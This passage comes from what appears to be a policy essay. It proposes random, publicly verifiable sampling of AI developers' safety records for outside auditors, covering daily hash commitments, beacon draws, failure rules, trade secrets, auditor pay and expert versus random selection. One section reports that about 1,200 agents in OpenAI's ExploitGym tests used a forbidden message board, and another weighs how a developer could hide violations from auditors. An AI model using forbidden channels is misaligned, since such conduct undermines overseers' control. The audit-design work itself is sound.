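The numbers of records are estimates at this stage. If the developer writes more, the rates stay the same and the auditor reads more.

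#### Daily commitments

Every evening, the developer combines the salted hashes of the day's records in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. Each root also covers the previous one, so the last root of the year commits the developer to all the year's records. The developer publishes a root even on days without records, so outsiders can't tell busy days from quiet ones.

If a model declared safe in a February test report misbehaves in June, the developer can only add a dated correction to that report, because the commitments are daily.

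In the first week of January, the developer publishes a list of the class, serial number and salted hash of every record. Anyone can rebuild the year's roots from this list and confirm that no serial number is missing or appears twice. The list also reveals the days on which the developer recorded high-risk tests or incidents. If this is still sensitive, the developer can give the list to the auditor alone and publish only the totals for each class, but relying parties then have to trust the auditor to check the list.

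#### The draw

The rule specifies the drand round due at noon on 15 January. The auditor commits to a secret number before the year begins and reveals it on 14 January. A hash of the rule, the last root, the auditor's number and the drand value selects 36 medium-class and 24 low-class records.

The auditor reads every record in the high class, so that class needs no draw. The auditor can read these records within days of each commitment instead of waiting for January, which matters if a record describes a danger that is still present.

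#### Confidential opening and public receipt

The developer opens the selected records only to the auditor, in a secure room on its own premises. The auditor checks each record against the published root, then compares it with the raw test results and computing logs behind it. The auditor also checks that each record is in the right class.

The auditor publishes a signed receipt with the rule, the roots, the two random numbers and the serial numbers of all the selected records. The receipt gives one of three results for each record (in order, violation, or not opened) and does not disclose what any record contains. A relying party can use the receipt to repeat the selection and confirm that the auditor accounted for every record drawn.

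#### When something goes wrong

The rule also has to settle in advance what happens when one of the parties or the beacon fails:

- A selected record that the developer does not open within five working days counts as a violation.
- If the developer may not show a record for legal reasons, it marks the record as exempt in that day's commitment. A regulator or a second auditor reads all exempt records or confirms the legal reason.
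- If the developer misses a daily commitment, all records from that day move to the high class. An honest developer with a broken server loses little by this, and a dishonest one gains no unread records.
- If the auditor does not reveal its number by the deadline, the draw uses the drand value alone, which is still unknown at that point.
- If the drand value is late, everyone waits for it. If drand has published nothing after 14 days, the draw uses a NIST beacon value for a later time that the rule already names.

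Drand members could exploit the last rule if enough of them colluded. They could compute the value early and, if they disliked the sample, stop the service to force a second draw. This would lower the chance of catching ten bad medium-class records from 66% to 43%. But they would have to shut down a public service for two weeks, which its other users would notice.

#### What the developer can get away with

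The auditor's chance of opening at least one bad record depends on where the ten are:

| Location of the ten bad records | Chance of opening at least one |
|---|---|
| At least one in the high class | 100% |
| All in the medium class | 66% |
| All in the low class | 34% |
| Scattered at random over all 1,000 | 65% |

A developer that knows the sampling rates would cheat in the low class, where it has to falsify routine checks or mislabel a more serious record. The auditor counts a wrong label as a violation. If 30 of the 600 low-class records are mislabelled, the auditor's sample of 24 will include at least one of them about 72% of the time. A single mislabelled record has only a 4% chance of being sampled, so the auditor also needs its own list of the dangerous-capability tests it expects to find.

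#### Who has to trust whom

Relying parties do not have to trust the auditor or the developer to select records fairly, as long as the auditor does not collude with a threshold of drand's members. They do have to trust the auditor to read the records carefully and report what it finds. The developer has to trust the auditor with its secrets, but it need not worry that the auditor chose records to benefit a competitor. The auditor depends on the developer to record everything, and can check this only with outside evidence such as computing bills. Everyone relies on someone, such as the regulator or a journalist, to have saved the daily roots as they appeared.

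### Trade secrets and personal data

Developers are most likely to object that an outsider would read material they want to protect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. They also worried that embedded staff might take proprietary information to rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators control their conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval rights over the full text of reports.

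A random draw does not increase the number of records an auditor reads, but it prevents the developer from keeping its most sensitive records out of the selection. The precautions for reading records therefore have to be good enough for any record that could be drawn.

The receipt may also reduce disputes about publication. Redactions are contentious because, as a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, information that a company considers valuable can also be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. If the parties agree on the form of the receipt a year in advance, they don't have to negotiate over whether the public may learn that 3 of 100 records contained violations, though they may still argue about how much to explain. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should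 test*). The auditor could publish the receipt on a fixed date and describe any dangerous weakness later.

Records also contain names of employees and users. The developer can hash each part of a record with a separate salt and then hash the results together. This lets it reveal the text of an incident report but withhold a user's name, and the auditor can still check the whole record against the root. The auditor may need an employee's name to interview that person, so the rule should state which parts the developer may withhold.

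### Staff time

If reading a record and checking the evidence behind it takes four hours, which is a guess, 100 records would take one person 400 hours, or about two and a half months. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI involves six people for four months, which is roughly ten times as much work. The comparison suggests that staff time isn't a decisive objection to auditing records that people wrote for other people to read.

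In the Hugging Face investigation, many transcripts of AI agents ran to millions of tokens, and a million tokens take about 50 hours to read at an ordinary speed. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. METR reports that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. For example, one agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart.

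Auditors can at least use a draw to choose which of the AI's judgements people check. If an AI reader passes 1,000 transcripts and is wrong about 50 of them, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of these errors about 96% of the time. Someone still has to recognise the error, and METR found spot checks difficult because short passages made little sense without context. The auditor would have to allow several hours for each check.

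### Rare and grave events

A sample can easily miss a single terrible decision, so the design opens every record in the high class. That only helps if the decision was recorded and labeled high. To learn about decisions that were unrecorded or mislabeled, an auditor needs employees who are free to come forward. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

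Some serious events, however, are not rare in the records. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym tests, and about 1,200 of them used the forbidden message board. If there were 30,000 agents, then 4% used the board, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one from those agents. With 90,000 agents, the chance would still have been about 74%. A reader would not have needed to know what to search for, since agents openly discussed the board in their reasoning.

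But a draw made afterward would not have prevented the attack, which took only a few days. Sampling can reveal large-scale problems. Stopping them in time takes continuous monitoring, and an audit can check whether the developer acted on the alerts.

### Auditors paid by the developer

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR and Transluce do not accept payment from OpenAI for their assessments, though OpenAI provides computing power. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for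 OpenAI's researchers.

A public draw stops a paid auditor from choosing harmless records, but not from approving a damaging one. To deter this, a second beacon value could select ten of the 100 records for another auditor to check. If the first auditor approved one record that showed a violation, the second would have a 10% chance of reading it, so the penalty would have to exceed nine times what the first auditor gains from being lenient. Losing the right to audit any AI developer might be a large enough penalty.

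*Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay the auditor, and on the alternatives. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund, and a beacon value could assign each of them an auditor from a list of qualified organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, Reuters notes. Random assignment would stop them from looking for a lenient auditor, but the list would be short, and conflicts of interest would shorten it further.

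### Random draws against expert judgement

The most serious objection to random draws is that an expert who knows where to look will find more. METR intends to follow its own priorities at OpenAI and adjust its searches and experiments as it learns. Random selection doesn't allow for such adjustments, while an expert who finds one suspicious record can go straight to the related ones.

How much the expert gains depends on whether bad records look suspicious. Suppose an expert who may open 100 of the 1,000 records has a 50% chance of picking each bad record that looks suspicious, but only a 2% chance of picking each one that the developer has made look ordinary. If the expert may open only 50, the chances fall to 30% and 1%. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the ten bad records as independent and leaves out the risk classes.

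| How the auditor chooses 100 records | Detection if bad records look suspicious | Detection if they look ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Expert chooses all 100 | 99.9% | 18% |
| Draw selects all 100 | 65% | 65% |
| Expert chooses 50, draw selects 50 of the rest | 98% | 47% |

Expert judgement is far better than a random draw at catching careless violations, but it does much worse against a developer that has studied what experts look for, as KPMG did with a consultant's help. A draw is equally likely to catch either kind of violation. Dividing the work between experts and a draw catches careless violations almost as often as expert judgement alone, and it more than doubles the chance of catching a developer that hides its violations well.

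The two methods also support different conclusions. If a random 100 of 1,000 records are all in order, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of all the records are bad. An expert's selection of 100 doesn't support such a statement, because the expert chose those records for being different from the other 900. Relying parties also have to trust the expert's reasons, which the expert may not be able to publish.

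An auditor that uses both a public draw and an expert's selection should start with the draw, so that the sample can supply leads for the expert to follow, and should report the two sets of results separately. Mixing them would make the developer look worse than it is, because the expert seeks out suspicious records, and nobody could estimate the true rate of problems.
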